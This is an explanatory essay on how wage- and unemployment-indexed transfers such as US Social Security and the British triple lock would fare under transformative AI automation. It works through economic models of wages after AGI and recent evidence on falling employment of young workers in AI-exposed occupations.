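# Whether transfers indexed to wages and jobs keep working under transformative automation

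## How a transfer tied to a labor-market number works

Many governments use a formula to set pensions and benefits. The formula uses a published labor-market number, such as the average wage or the unemployment rate, to determine how much to pay or when to start or stop paying. The legislature then doesn't have to vote on the amount every year, and recipients know roughly what to expect.

Tying transfers to wages and jobs assumes that these track the whole economy reasonably well. That assumption would be much weaker under transformative automation, in which machines can do most paid work, because output could grow rapidly while wages stayed flat or fell. The question is whether the transfers would still be the right size, arrive at the right time and be affordable.

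### An American pension, step by step

US Social Security pays retirement, disability and survivor benefits to about 71.6 million people. Its benefit formula uses the national average wage index. To update the index, the Social Security Administration divides the country's total pay for a year by the number of workers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2021). For 2019, that was about $8.79 trillion divided by 169.3 million workers, or $51,916 each. The agency then raises the previous year's index by the same percentage that this average grew. The Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations* lists the 2025 index as $72,800.33, up 4.23 percent from 2024.

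The index affects a new pension in two ways. First, the agency restates a worker's old earnings at a recent wage level. Someone who earned $20,000 in 2000 and turned 60 in 2010 gets credit for $25,921, because the index rose from $32,155 to $41,674 in between. The agency then averages the best 35 years and converts the result to a monthly figure. Second, the dollar limits in the pension formula, called "bend points", move with the index. For a person who turns 62 in 2027, the basic pension is 90 percent of the first $1,340 of monthly earnings, 32 percent of the part between $1,340 and $8,077, and 15 percent of anything above.

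As a result, new pensions grow about as fast as wages and replace a fairly steady share of earnings from one generation to the next. In the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026), a medium earner born in 1960 has average monthly earnings of $4,623 and a basic pension of $2,073, equal to 45 percent of those earnings.

This is a wage-indexed benefit, meaning it rises or falls in proportion to average wages. Strictly, only the starting pension is wage-indexed. After age 62, the yearly increases follow consumer prices, so later wage growth doesn't raise the pensions of people who have already retired.

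### The parts of a rule

The index is the published number that the formula uses, and the choice matters more than it may seem. Several European countries run pension accounts that exist only on paper, to which the state adds interest each year. The OECD's *Recent pension reforms* compares how they set that interest. Sweden and Norway use the growth of the average wage, Latvia and Poland the growth of the total wage bill, and Italy the growth of GDP. These numbers normally move more or less together, but they would diverge if machines took over most production.

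Every rule also has a lag, because the data take time to collect. The US agency takes about nine months to collect its wage data, and the formula for people who turn 62 in 2027 uses the index for 2025. The lag is shorter in Britain, where the work and pensions secretary, McFadden (2026), announced in *Statutory review of state pension and benefit rates* that the state pension would rise 3.9 percent in April 2027, matching the growth of average weekly earnings in the year to May–July 2026.

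Many rules have a floor or a cap. The British pension follows a "triple lock," which raises it by the highest of price inflation, earnings growth or 2.5 percent. Earnings growth was the highest of the three this time. Most working-age benefits follow prices alone and will rise by 3.5 percent. The United States caps the earnings subject to Social Security tax, at $192,300 in 2027. Earnings above the cap also don't count toward a worker's Social Security pension.

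U.S. Social Security has floors under some amounts but not others. The limit on taxable earnings cannot fall, and a pension already being paid cannot fall when prices drop, but the bend points can. The wage index has fallen only once, by 1.51 percent in 2009, and two years later the bend points fell from $761 and $4,586 to $749 and $4,517. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Benefits and the Effect of Declines in Average Wages* (2020) gives an example of a larger drop. If the index fell by 5 percent in the year a typical earner turned 60, that person's basic pension would fall from $1,658.60 to $1,579.80 a month. The loss of $945.60 a year would last, because every later price adjustment would start from the lower base.

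Social Security relies mainly on a tax on wages, but a government could instead fund a wage-indexed benefit with a tax on profits or consumption. The program's finances would then be quite different, even with the same benefit formula.

The last element is the override, a government decision to suspend or change what the formula prescribes. Britain used one in 2022, when it suspended the triple lock for a year after earnings had jumped in the summer of 2021 as the pandemic furlough scheme wound down, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies (2023), a London research institute. Overrides can correct a bad reading, but they also mean that a formula is only as reliable as the government's commitment to it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, in which a promise is best to make in advance but tempting to break later.

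### Two basic formulas

Most of these programs are variations on two designs. A proportional rule scales a starting amount by the change in the index:

benefit = base benefit × (index now ÷ index at start)

A benefit of $1,000 in 2000 that followed the American wage index would have reached about $2,264 in 2025, because the index rose from 32,154.82 to 72,800.33. A 1 percent change in the index moves the benefit by 1 percent, whatever caused the change.

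It can matter a great deal whether an indexing rule applies to a payment's yearly growth or to its level. Britain's triple lock applies to yearly growth, so a single unusual year raises the pension permanently. Between 2010 and 2023 the pension rose by 60 percent, while prices rose by 42 percent and earnings by 40 percent. The pension rose faster than both because it followed whichever was higher each year. From April 2030 the government plans to target a level instead. Under the plan, which a minister described in a parliamentary exchange, *State Retirement Pensions* (Stedman-Scott and Sherlock, 2026), the pension would still rise by at least inflation or 2.5 percent, and by more only when needed to keep its 2029/30 value relative to average earnings.

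A trigger rule uses a threshold in the index to switch a payment on or off:

payment = fixed amount if the index is at or beyond the threshold, and zero otherwise

The American Extended Benefits program lengthens unemployment insurance when a state's unemployment is high. The AI company Anthropic (2026) has proposed something similar for job losses from AI, with the unemployment rate as the main signal.

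Errors in the index affect the two designs differently. If the index is off by 1 percent, a proportional benefit is also off by 1 percent, which is tolerable. With a trigger, even a large error may have no effect when the index is far from the threshold, but an error of a tenth of a point can determine whether the trigger is met when the index is close. How well a trigger works therefore depends mostly on the choice of threshold, and designers usually have only past recessions to base it on. A program can use both designs, as when unemployment insurance pays a fraction of a person's old wage for a period that depends on a trigger.

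### When is a rule well calibrated?

Calibration means choosing the numbers in the rule: the base amount, the threshold, the floor, the tax rate. A well-calibrated rule passes three tests.

Adequacy depends on whether the payment keeps up with recipients' needs and with average income. A benefit can keep up with one but not the other. Britain linked its state pension to prices from 1980, which preserved its buying power, but the pension fell from 26 percent of average full-time earnings in 1979 to less than 16 percent by 2008. Whether that counts as failure depends on whether a pension is supposed to prevent hardship or to give retired people a share in growth, and most governments seem to want some of each.

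A program is solvent if the revenue assigned to it covers its cost. The OECD notes that growth in the total wage bill equals growth in the average wage plus growth in employment. Suppose a simplified pension equals a fraction *b* of the average wage *w* and is paid to *N* pensioners out of a tax at rate *t* on the wages of *L* workers. The cost is *b* × *w* × *N* and the revenue is *t* × *w* × *L*. The wage cancels, so the program balances when *b* × *N* = *t* × *L*. In this simple setting, lower wages do not unbalance the budget because they reduce cost and revenue in the same proportion, but a fall in the number of workers does because it reduces only revenue.

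Existing programs can fail the test even without automation. The trustees of Social Security expect its retirement trust fund to run out in 2032, after which revenue would cover about 78 percent of the pensions the formula prescribes. In Britain, the Institute for Fiscal Studies (2026) estimates that the triple lock has added £16 billion a year to a pension bill of £154 billion, compared with indexing pensions to earnings alone. It estimates that the extra cost by 2050 could range from £5 billion to £40 billion a year, depending on how much earnings and prices fluctuate.

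A transfer is well timed if payments start and stop when the need does. Timing matters most for automatic stabilizers, which are taxes or benefits that cushion incomes in a downturn without a new law. A two-year lag would defeat the purpose of unemployment insurance, but it does little harm to a pension that someone will draw for decades.

The tests conflict. In a bad year, a floor under a benefit improves adequacy but worsens solvency, often by a similar amount of money.

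### What the common indexes measure

The average wage is total pay divided by the number of workers, while the median wage is the pay of the worker in the middle. In 2023 the average was $63,932.64 and the median was $43,222.81, according to the Social Security Administration. The average is higher because a small number of very high earners pull it up. The American index uses the average and includes pay above the limit on taxable earnings. A boom in pay at the very top would therefore raise new pensions for everybody, but the pay above the limit would bring in no payroll tax.

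The average wage also depends on who is employed. If one worker earns $20,000 and another earns $60,000, the average is $40,000. If the lower-paid worker loses the job, the average rises to $60,000, though nobody got a raise. A change in the average wage caused by who is still employed is called a composition effect. Even without a composition effect, an average per worker leaves out people who no longer earn wages. In 2009, according to Social Security Administration data, the number of workers fell by 2.9 percent and total pay by 4.4 percent, but the average wage fell by only 1.5 percent. In 2020, the number of workers fell by 1 percent and the average wage rose by 2.8 percent.

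The labor share is the part of national income paid to workers in wages and benefits. The rest goes mostly to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. The split matters to finance ministries because most European countries tax labor more heavily than capital (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026, *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*).

None of these numbers directly measures labor scarcity, which is how much output would be lost if there were fewer workers. Wages have been a rough proxy for it, but they probably would not remain one once machines can do the same work.

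The unemployment rate, the usual index for triggers, is the share of the labor force that has no job and is looking for one. It alone cannot show whether the jobs are coming back. Anthropic's framework separates a temporary shock, which calls for support that ends with the recovery, from an enduring restructuring, in which demand for human labor stays much lower. The two could look identical in the first few months, but the restructuring would be a regime change, a lasting change in how the economy works that breaks relationships estimated on past data.

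### Three test cases

To compare rules, suppose an economy starts with an output of 100 and 60 workers who earn 1 each. Total wages are 60, so the labor share is 60 percent. Automation then doubles output to 200, with prices and population unchanged. The table shows three possible outcomes for workers.

| | Start | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
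| Workers | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Wage per worker | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total wages | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Labor share | 60% | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Income from capital | 40 | 140 | 140 | 170 |

In Case 1, a third of the workers lose their jobs and the rest get a large raise. In Case 2, workers' jobs and pay stay the same, and the owners of capital get the whole gain. In Case 3, all workers keep their jobs, but at half the pay.

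These cases are illustrations, not forecasts. A doubling of output is far beyond what most current models of AI consider. In the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues, for example, automation raises European output by 12 percent. One case would not be enough, because economists have not settled whether automation will raise or lower wages. In the same model, wages rise when capital is freely available at a fixed price and fall when the capital stock cannot grow.

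The common indexes would measure the three economies very differently. The average wage is up by half in Case 1, flat in Case 2 and down by half in Case 3. Total wages are unchanged in Cases 1 and 2, and the labor share is the same in both, although 20 people are out of work in Case 1 and none are in Case 2. A trigger set at 10 percent unemployment would fire in Case 1, if enough of the 20 kept looking for work, but not in Case 3, where every worker has taken a 50 percent pay cut.

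## What wages measure before and after machines can do the same work

Benefit formulas use wages partly because wages normally reflect how much an economy needs its workers. A firm gains from hiring another worker as long as that person adds more to output than the job pays. When many firms compete for the same people, they bid up pay until that gain disappears. The wage then equals the output that one more worker adds, which economists call the marginal product of labor.

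One more worker adds more when workers are scarce, because each worker has more equipment to use and firms give up the least valuable jobs first. The starting economy in the three test cases can illustrate this. It has 60 workers who earn 1 each and 40 units of machines that also earn 1 each. Suppose workers and machines combine according to a standard textbook formula, where *c* is a constant that makes output equal 100:

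output = *c* × machines^0.4 × workers^0.6

If half the workers leave, output falls to about 66 and the wage rises to 1.32. Someone who saw only the wage would correctly infer that workers had become scarcer.

### An economy where compute can replace workers

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what wages would measure in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of economically valuable work. In the model, either people or computers can do a given kind of work:

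work done = human labor + (compute ÷ α)

Compute is the economy's capacity to run computations. For physical work, it also includes energy. The number α is the compute needed to replicate one unit of a person's work, and it is infinite for tasks nobody knows how to automate. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for all work and that total compute keeps growing without limit. A finite α can still be very high. Restrepo treats a therapist's "human touch" this way, as something enough compute could make up for.

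The model divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing unless it gets more bottleneck work or pays ever higher prices for it. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, growing food and advancing science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Hospitality, crafts and customer support may be supplementary.

Machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people produced energy, for example, it would stay scarce because the number of people is limited. As compute expanded everything else, the price of energy would rise until it was worth using compute to produce energy too. In Restrepo's model, people can still keep a specialty of their own, as the principle of comparative advantage suggests they always would, but only in supplementary work.

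Once compute does part of all bottleneck work, a person who does a job frees up the compute that would otherwise have done it. People and compute then add together in production. If all work is bottleneck work, the formula is:

output = A × (Q + the sum over all skills of CEU(s) × H(s))

Here Q is total machine compute, A is the output from one more unit of compute, and H(s) is the number of workers with skill *s*. CEU(s), short for "compute-equivalent units", is the compute needed to replicate the most compute-intensive work that a person with that skill can do. Workers specialize in that work because it saves the most compute. Their wage is the value of the compute they save:

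W(s) = A × CEU(s)

The number of workers affects output but does not appear in the wage formula, because the cost of a machine substitute sets the wage. If half the workers with a skill left, compute would do their work at the same cost and the others would earn the same as before, so the wage no longer indicates how scarce labor is.

Case 2, in which output doubles and pay stays the same, fits the formula. Let A equal 1 and let each of the 60 workers be worth one unit of compute. With 40 units of machine compute, output is 40 + 60 = 100. With 140 units, it is 140 + 60 = 200. The wage is 1 × 1 = 1 with either amount. The table compares this with the textbook economy.

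| | Textbook economy | Restrepo's economy |
|---|---|---|
| Start: 60 workers, 40 machines | output 100, wage 1 | output 100, wage 1 |
| Workers fall to 30 | output 66, wage 1.32 | output 70, wage 1 |
| Machines rise to 140 | output 165, wage 1.65 | output 200, wage 1 |

The two economies start with the same output, wage and labor share. The difference appears only when the number of workers or machines changes. In the textbook economy, more machines make each worker more valuable, so wages rise along with output. In Restrepo's economy, all the additional output goes to the owners of compute.

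The wage in Restrepo's economy is still a marginal product, since each worker who leaves reduces output by 1. But it no longer measures how much the economy depends on labor. Losing half the workers would reduce output by 30 percent at the start and by 15 percent once output has doubled. If machine compute grew to 1,140 units, the loss would be 2.5 percent, though the wage would still be 1.

Restrepo expects the labor share to approach zero in the long run. The paper puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, so eight billion brains would perform roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. That is far more than its figure of 10²¹ for all existing computers, but a negligible fraction of the 10⁵⁴ it cites as a possible long-run total.

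### What can still change the wage

Suppose better software halves the compute needed to replicate a bookkeeper, from 1 unit to 0.5. If bookkeeping is a small part of the economy, A barely changes and the wage falls from 1 to about 0.5. The wage falls because replacing a bookkeeper takes less compute, even if there are just as many bookkeepers as before and their work is just as useful.

A general improvement in software, by contrast, doesn't change the wage. If all work needs half as much compute, each unit of compute produces twice as much, so A doubles, CEU(s) halves, and the wage stays at 1. A skill therefore loses value when the compute needed to replicate it falls relative to the compute needed for other work. Only a worker's most compute-intensive task matters, because if another task comes to need less compute, the worker can continue with the most intensive one at the same pay.

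People who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than A × CEU(s), because at any higher wage automating their work would be cheaper. A shortage of workers in one such occupation can still raise pay up to that ceiling, so wages below it still carry some information about scarcity.

Before machines can do all of a worker's tasks, pay can be well above the ceiling. Restrepo describes two possible transitions. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, workers move to their remaining tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and software is the obstacle, firms automate each task as soon as they can, and pay can jump up or down. When the last task is automated, the wage for that skill always falls, because workers earned the premium by being the only ones who could do the work.

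Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, points to American data-center construction, where workers earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 percent more than on other building projects. This premium reflects scarcity, but it would be at risk if machines could do the same work, so high wages today are weak evidence of high wages later.

### Why wages might rise and then collapse

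Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the path to full automation in more detail. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and the economy needs some of every task.

In the model, automation affects wages in two opposite ways. It lets plentiful capital take over more tasks, which raises output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes each worker's labor less valuable. With a fixed amount of capital, the gain in output outweighs the crowding only in the early stages of automation. In an example with ten times as much capital as labor, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85 percent.

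The wage stops falling when a unit of labor earns no more than a unit of capital. From then on, output is A × (K + L), where K is capital and L is labor, and the wage is A. Restrepo's model has the same additive form, but here it can arise while machines still can't do some tasks, as long as there are more than enough workers for those tasks. If K and L are equal, this condition is met when machines can do half of all tasks.

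More capital moves the turning point further away, so the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. For the same reason, the effect on wages in Bastani and colleagues' model depends on the supply of capital. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios of automation and investment, all starting with a labor share of 66 percent.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
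|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks that need people shrinks by 1 percent a year and never reaches zero | They rise nearly as fast as output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
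| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, wages collapse and then stay flat, while output growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year. In the bout of automation scenario, wages collapse in a similar way at first, but investment then catches up and labor becomes scarce again. A government that saw wages collapse in year 4 would have trouble telling from wage data alone whether the fall was temporary.

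Case 3, in which output doubles and pay halves, can occur in this model. If A is 0.5, then 60 workers and 340 units of capital produce 0.5 × 400 = 200. The wage was 1 before because labor was scarce, and it falls to 0.5 when that scarcity ends.

Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as in an economy with no compute. People in that economy produce everything without machines, so after AGI they could always set up a zone without AI and produce the same output. This is consistent with Korinek and Suh's results, where workers also end up no worse off than they would be without any machines. Workers in their model do end up worse off than in a partly automated economy, where machines made their work more valuable, and that is the more relevant comparison for a pension formula today.

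In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) give evidence that automation still raises wages in rich countries. By definition, the wage equals the labor share times output per worker, so automation can raise wages while reducing the labor share if output per worker grows enough. They estimate that a lower labor share would raise average wages in all twelve countries they study, including the United States. They attribute about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labor share.

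Autor and Kausik's estimates come from decades in which labor was scarce, so they are weak evidence about what happens past Korinek and Suh's turning point. They show that a falling labor share isn't enough to conclude that wages are about to fall. The method also assumes competitive markets. If the labor share falls because large firms gain market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too.

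### Reasons labor might stay scarce

Restrepo's result requires that machines can do all essential work at some finite cost. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, consider what happens if a few tasks always need people. In their model, every task is a "weak link", so even unlimited amounts of the other tasks can't make up for a shortage of any one. They estimate that if AI did half of all human work, by value, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by only 18 percent.

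Labor's long-run share of income depends heavily on what happens to the last few tasks that need people. If 3 percent of all tasks always need people, machine work eventually becomes so abundant that only human work limits output, and labor's share rises to 100 percent. If machines can do everything, labor's share falls to zero. If the fraction of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, labor's share can stay near its current level.

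The wage eventually stops responding to the number of workers in both the 3 percent case and Restrepo's model, but for different reasons. In the 3 percent case, output would fall by half if half the workers left, and the wage would equal output per worker. Unlike in Restrepo's model, the wage would therefore still be a good guide to average income and to how much the economy depended on labor.

Jones and Tonetti chose the 3 percent to illustrate a possibility, so it isn't evidence that such tasks exist. Their simulations suggest that it could take a long time to learn which of the three assumptions is right. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth looks almost the same under all three for the next 75 years. If the whole economy starts to improve as fast as the computer industry has, the growth rates diverge within a few decades.

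People might also stay scarce because customers want a person. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where human involvement is part of what people pay for. It could include a doctor who delivers a diagnosis after machines have done all the other work. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas described an experiment in which people offered real money for an art print, and offered much more when they believed a person had made it. Offers for the human-made print fell a lot when there were 500 copies, but offers for the AI print didn't change. This suggests that the premium depends on exclusivity, which would make it harder to extend to a whole workforce. Imas also stressed that nobody has good data on how much people would pay for human involvement across the economy.

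Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows how even a mild preference of this kind could be enough. Suppose a person's satisfaction from *K* units of machine-made goods and *L* units of human service is:

10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine-made goods provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human service, but people tire of them as they become plentiful, so their prices fall. If *L* stays at 1, human service's share of spending rises from about 12 percent when *K* is 2 to 52 percent when *K* is 5 and 99 percent when *K* is 10.

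The essay argues that this probably won't happen, because the formula holds the range of goods fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would get tired of horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on singers, but people went on to invent cars and smartphones. AI could keep inventing things to buy, and many of them would compete with human service for people's limited time. This argument seems persuasive against a rising labor share, but it is less decisive about wages, which could grow in absolute terms even as labor's share shrank.

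New kinds of work may also appear. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labor share settles at about 40 percent if no new human tasks appear and about 60 percent if enough appear to offset automation. The simulation assumes that people will do the new tasks. Korinek and Suh dispute this, arguing that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Prompt engineering, for example, involves defining a goal, writing, reading and evaluating, all of which people did before. A machine that already had those abilities could do the new job too.

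Jobs may disappear more slowly than tasks, because most jobs combine several. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models a job as fully automated only when machines can do all its core tasks. If machines can do 90 percent of tasks, and those tasks are spread randomly across jobs, about 41 percent of jobs with five core tasks still need a person. At 99 percent, about 5 percent do. This can delay the loss of human jobs for a long time, but the eventual decline is steep.

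Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, raise several objections to Restrepo's model. One is that no amount of compute can replace an athlete, because human struggle is part of what makes sport valuable. They concede that the economy could grow without automating such work, so this objection is a better reason to expect some wages to hold up than to expect labor to remain important. They also doubt that computing power will keep growing as fast as it has, since chips are approaching physical limits. Slower growth would delay the outcome Restrepo describes, perhaps for so long that the transition would matter more than the outcome itself.

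Output may not keep rising with compute if growth depends on something that neither people nor machines can make more of, such as rare minerals. Korinek and Suh tested this by giving a fixed resource a 10 percent role in production. Even in their business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about 10 years, and labor stopped being scarce after 25.

### When wages remain informative

Wages remain a useful sign of labor scarcity if some valuable work still requires people and there aren't too many people to do it. In Korinek and Suh's model, if machines can do 90 percent of tasks, labor stays scarce only when the economy has more than nine units of capital per unit of labor. At 99 percent, it needs more than 99. Demand for human service could also keep labor scarce, if the additional spending doesn't go to new machine-made goods instead.

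Wages equal what a worker adds only if firms also compete for workers. Thompson and colleagues worry that owners of AI systems could gain enough political power to change how the economy distributes income. Wages might then depend more on bargaining and law than on scarcity or the cost of compute.

Wages can rise even when these conditions don't hold. In an extension of Korinek and Suh's model, AI also automates research, so technology (A) improves quickly. Wages then rise even though people and machines are interchangeable, because a unit of either produces more. A wage-indexed benefit would grow too, but only because technology was improving fast enough.

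An average wage is even harder to interpret when automation affects some workers before others. Suppose machines can replace 40 of the 60 workers in the test economy. Those 40 workers' pay falls to 0.5, while the other 20 become scarcer and earn 2. The average is still 1, as it was before, but the cost of a machine now sets the pay of two-thirds of the workforce.

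## What job-market statistics show while work is being automated

A benefit formula can only use published statistics. The main candidates are the average wage, the median wage, the unemployment rate, the participation rate and the labor share. Each statistic covers only some people or some kinds of income, and automation can move people and income outside that coverage.

### What each index counts

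An average wage, whether per worker or per hour, leaves out people without jobs, so changes in who is employed can move it a lot (the composition effect). Suppose 50 workers earn 20 each and 50 earn 40. Total pay is 3,000 and the average is 30. If 25 of the low-paid workers lose their jobs, total pay falls to 2,500, but the average rises to 2,500 ÷ 75 = 33.3. A wage-indexed benefit would rise by 11 percent while the wages available to tax fell by 17 percent.

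The average wage rises when below-average earners lose their jobs and falls when above-average earners do. If 25 of the high-paid workers had lost their jobs instead, it would have dropped to 26.7. AI's effect on the average wage therefore depends partly on whether it replaces junior staff or senior professionals.

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers cut 20.5 million jobs in April 2020, when the pandemic closed restaurants, hotels and shops, and that average hourly earnings rose 4.7 percent that month, to $30.01. It said the increase largely reflected job losses among lower-paid workers. A formula that used this monthly figure would have raised benefits by almost 5 percent in the worst month for American jobs on record. British earnings data had a related distortion in 2021.

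Social Security's index is yearly and counts everyone who earned any wages during the year. If the 25 low-paid workers lost their jobs at midyear, each would earn 10 that year instead of 20, and the average would be 2,750 ÷ 100 = 27.5. The next year they would earn nothing and drop out of the count, so the average would jump to 33.3. The index would fall by 8 percent and then rise by 21 percent, although all the job losses happened at once and nobody's rate of pay changed. A worker who turned 60 in the second year would get a pension about 21 percent higher than one with the same past earnings who turned 60 in the first.

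The composition effect also affects the median wage, even though the median doesn't depend on how much the highest earners make. In the example, the median starts at 30, halfway between the two wage levels, and jumps to 40 once only 25 of the 75 remaining workers are low-paid. Real wages are spread more evenly, so the median would still rise, but by less.

The US unemployment rate comes from a monthly household survey. People generally count as unemployed if they have no job, are available to work and have looked for a job in the past four weeks. Anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed. The rate can therefore stay low if people give up searching, stay in college or work only a few hours.

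The survey can also misclassify people when conditions change quickly. The official unemployment rate for April 2020 was 14.7 percent, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that it would have been almost 5 percentage points higher if interviewers had correctly recorded everyone on temporary layoff. An error that large could easily determine whether a trigger tied to the unemployment rate was met.

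Even an accurate unemployment rate can look normal while the job market changes a lot. Anthropic describes a scenario in which the rate is 5 percent while AI steadily reduces the value of skills that workers spent years acquiring. Anthropic recommends that governments also watch participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of income.

The participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It falls when unemployed people stop looking for work, which the unemployment rate misses, but also when the population ages or more young people study. Economists often use the rate for ages 25 to 54 to avoid both problems, but that leaves out most of the young workers whom AI may be affecting first.

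The labor share is harder to measure because it requires an estimate of all income in the economy. Statisticians have to decide how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work and how much is a return on capital. They also revise the figures for years, and business owners can relabel their wages as profits.

The labor share can fall without workers being worse off, as in Case 2, where profits grow and wages stay the same. In an ordinary recession it can rise, because profits often fall faster than pay. If total pay fell from 3,000 to 2,500 while output fell from 5,000 to 4,000, the labor share would rise from 60 to 62.5 percent.

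The next table applies all five indexes to the 100 workers, with output fixed at 5,000.

| | Average wage | Median wage | Unemployment | Participation | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 25 low-paid workers lose their jobs and keep looking | 33.3 | 40 | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| 25 low-paid workers lose their jobs and stop looking | 33.3 | 40 | 0% | 75% | 50% |
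| 25 high-paid workers lose their jobs and keep looking | 26.7 | 20 | 25% | 100% | 40% |
| Everyone keeps their job but takes a one-sixth pay cut | 25 | 25 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Workers as a group lose the same 500 in the two low-paid cases and in the pay-cut case. The average wage rises in the first two and falls in the third. Only the labor share falls by the same amount in all three, but it doesn't show whether the loss came from lost jobs or lower pay.

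### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The best-known evidence on which job-market statistics AI is already changing comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States, partly because its sample is much larger than the national household survey's. The survey reaches 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages each month and records earnings for only 10,000 to 12,000 of them. The ADP sample includes earnings for at least 250,000 workers aged 22 to 25 alone. The study found that employment of this age group in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to the least exposed, after controlling for changes that affected whole firms.

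In the August 2026 follow-up, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extend the data to June 2026. The data cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that were in the data throughout. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of the tasks a language model could do or speed up, then compare young workers in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

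Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

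The change barely shows in the totals. Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones.

Firms mainly hired fewer young people and did not lay off more of them. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose a job, and this decline was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. An index based on layoffs would therefore not have shown the change. The unemployment rate would include young people who were looking for work, but not those who stayed in college or stopped searching.

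Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay trends by age or exposure. A composition effect could distort this comparison, because when firms hire fewer beginners, their remaining workers have more experience and higher pay. The researchers therefore checked two narrower groups. Among people who stayed at the same firm, inflation-adjusted base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the differences were small and not specific to young workers. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure.

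Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which are largest in many of the exposed occupations, so base-pay data may miss some pay cuts. Wages may also be slow to adjust.

So far, the effect on a national average wage would be very small. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. An 11 percent fall in the number of these exposed young workers removes at most about 0.6 percent of all workers. If the workers removed earned 60 percent of the average wage, their absence would raise the average by about 0.25 percent over three and a half years. By comparison, the Social Security wage index rose by 4.23 percent in 2025 alone. The fall in young workers would therefore raise a wage-indexed benefit only slightly.

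### How much of this is AI, and how widespread is it?

The timing is one reason for doubt. Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Rising interest rates could explain a slowdown that began then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates hardly changes their result.

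They also calculate that a return to normal after the pandemic could account for about 13 percentage points of the decline. Exposed occupations had gained that much on the least exposed ones by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30 points, which leaves about 17 points to explain.

Adjusting for education changes the estimate more. Jobs exposed to AI tend to require a degree, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates shrinks the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths from about 18 points to 9. The smaller number is the better estimate if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt young graduates. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn in college, this adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

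The gap between the most and least exposed fifths is also smaller in national data than in ADP's. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero, while the comparable ADP figure is 13.2 points. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, but very different for education, health and public administration. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The decline in entry-level white-collar jobs therefore seems fairly well established, but its size across the whole economy seems less certain.

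Some young people may have left payroll jobs to work for themselves. Palagashvili (2026) reported in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *AI and the American Workforce*, that solo self-employment rose by 20 percent between 2022–2023 and 2025 in the ten occupations most exposed to AI, but hardly changed in the ten least exposed. These figures don't establish that AI caused the increase, or that the newly self-employed were the young people missing from payrolls.

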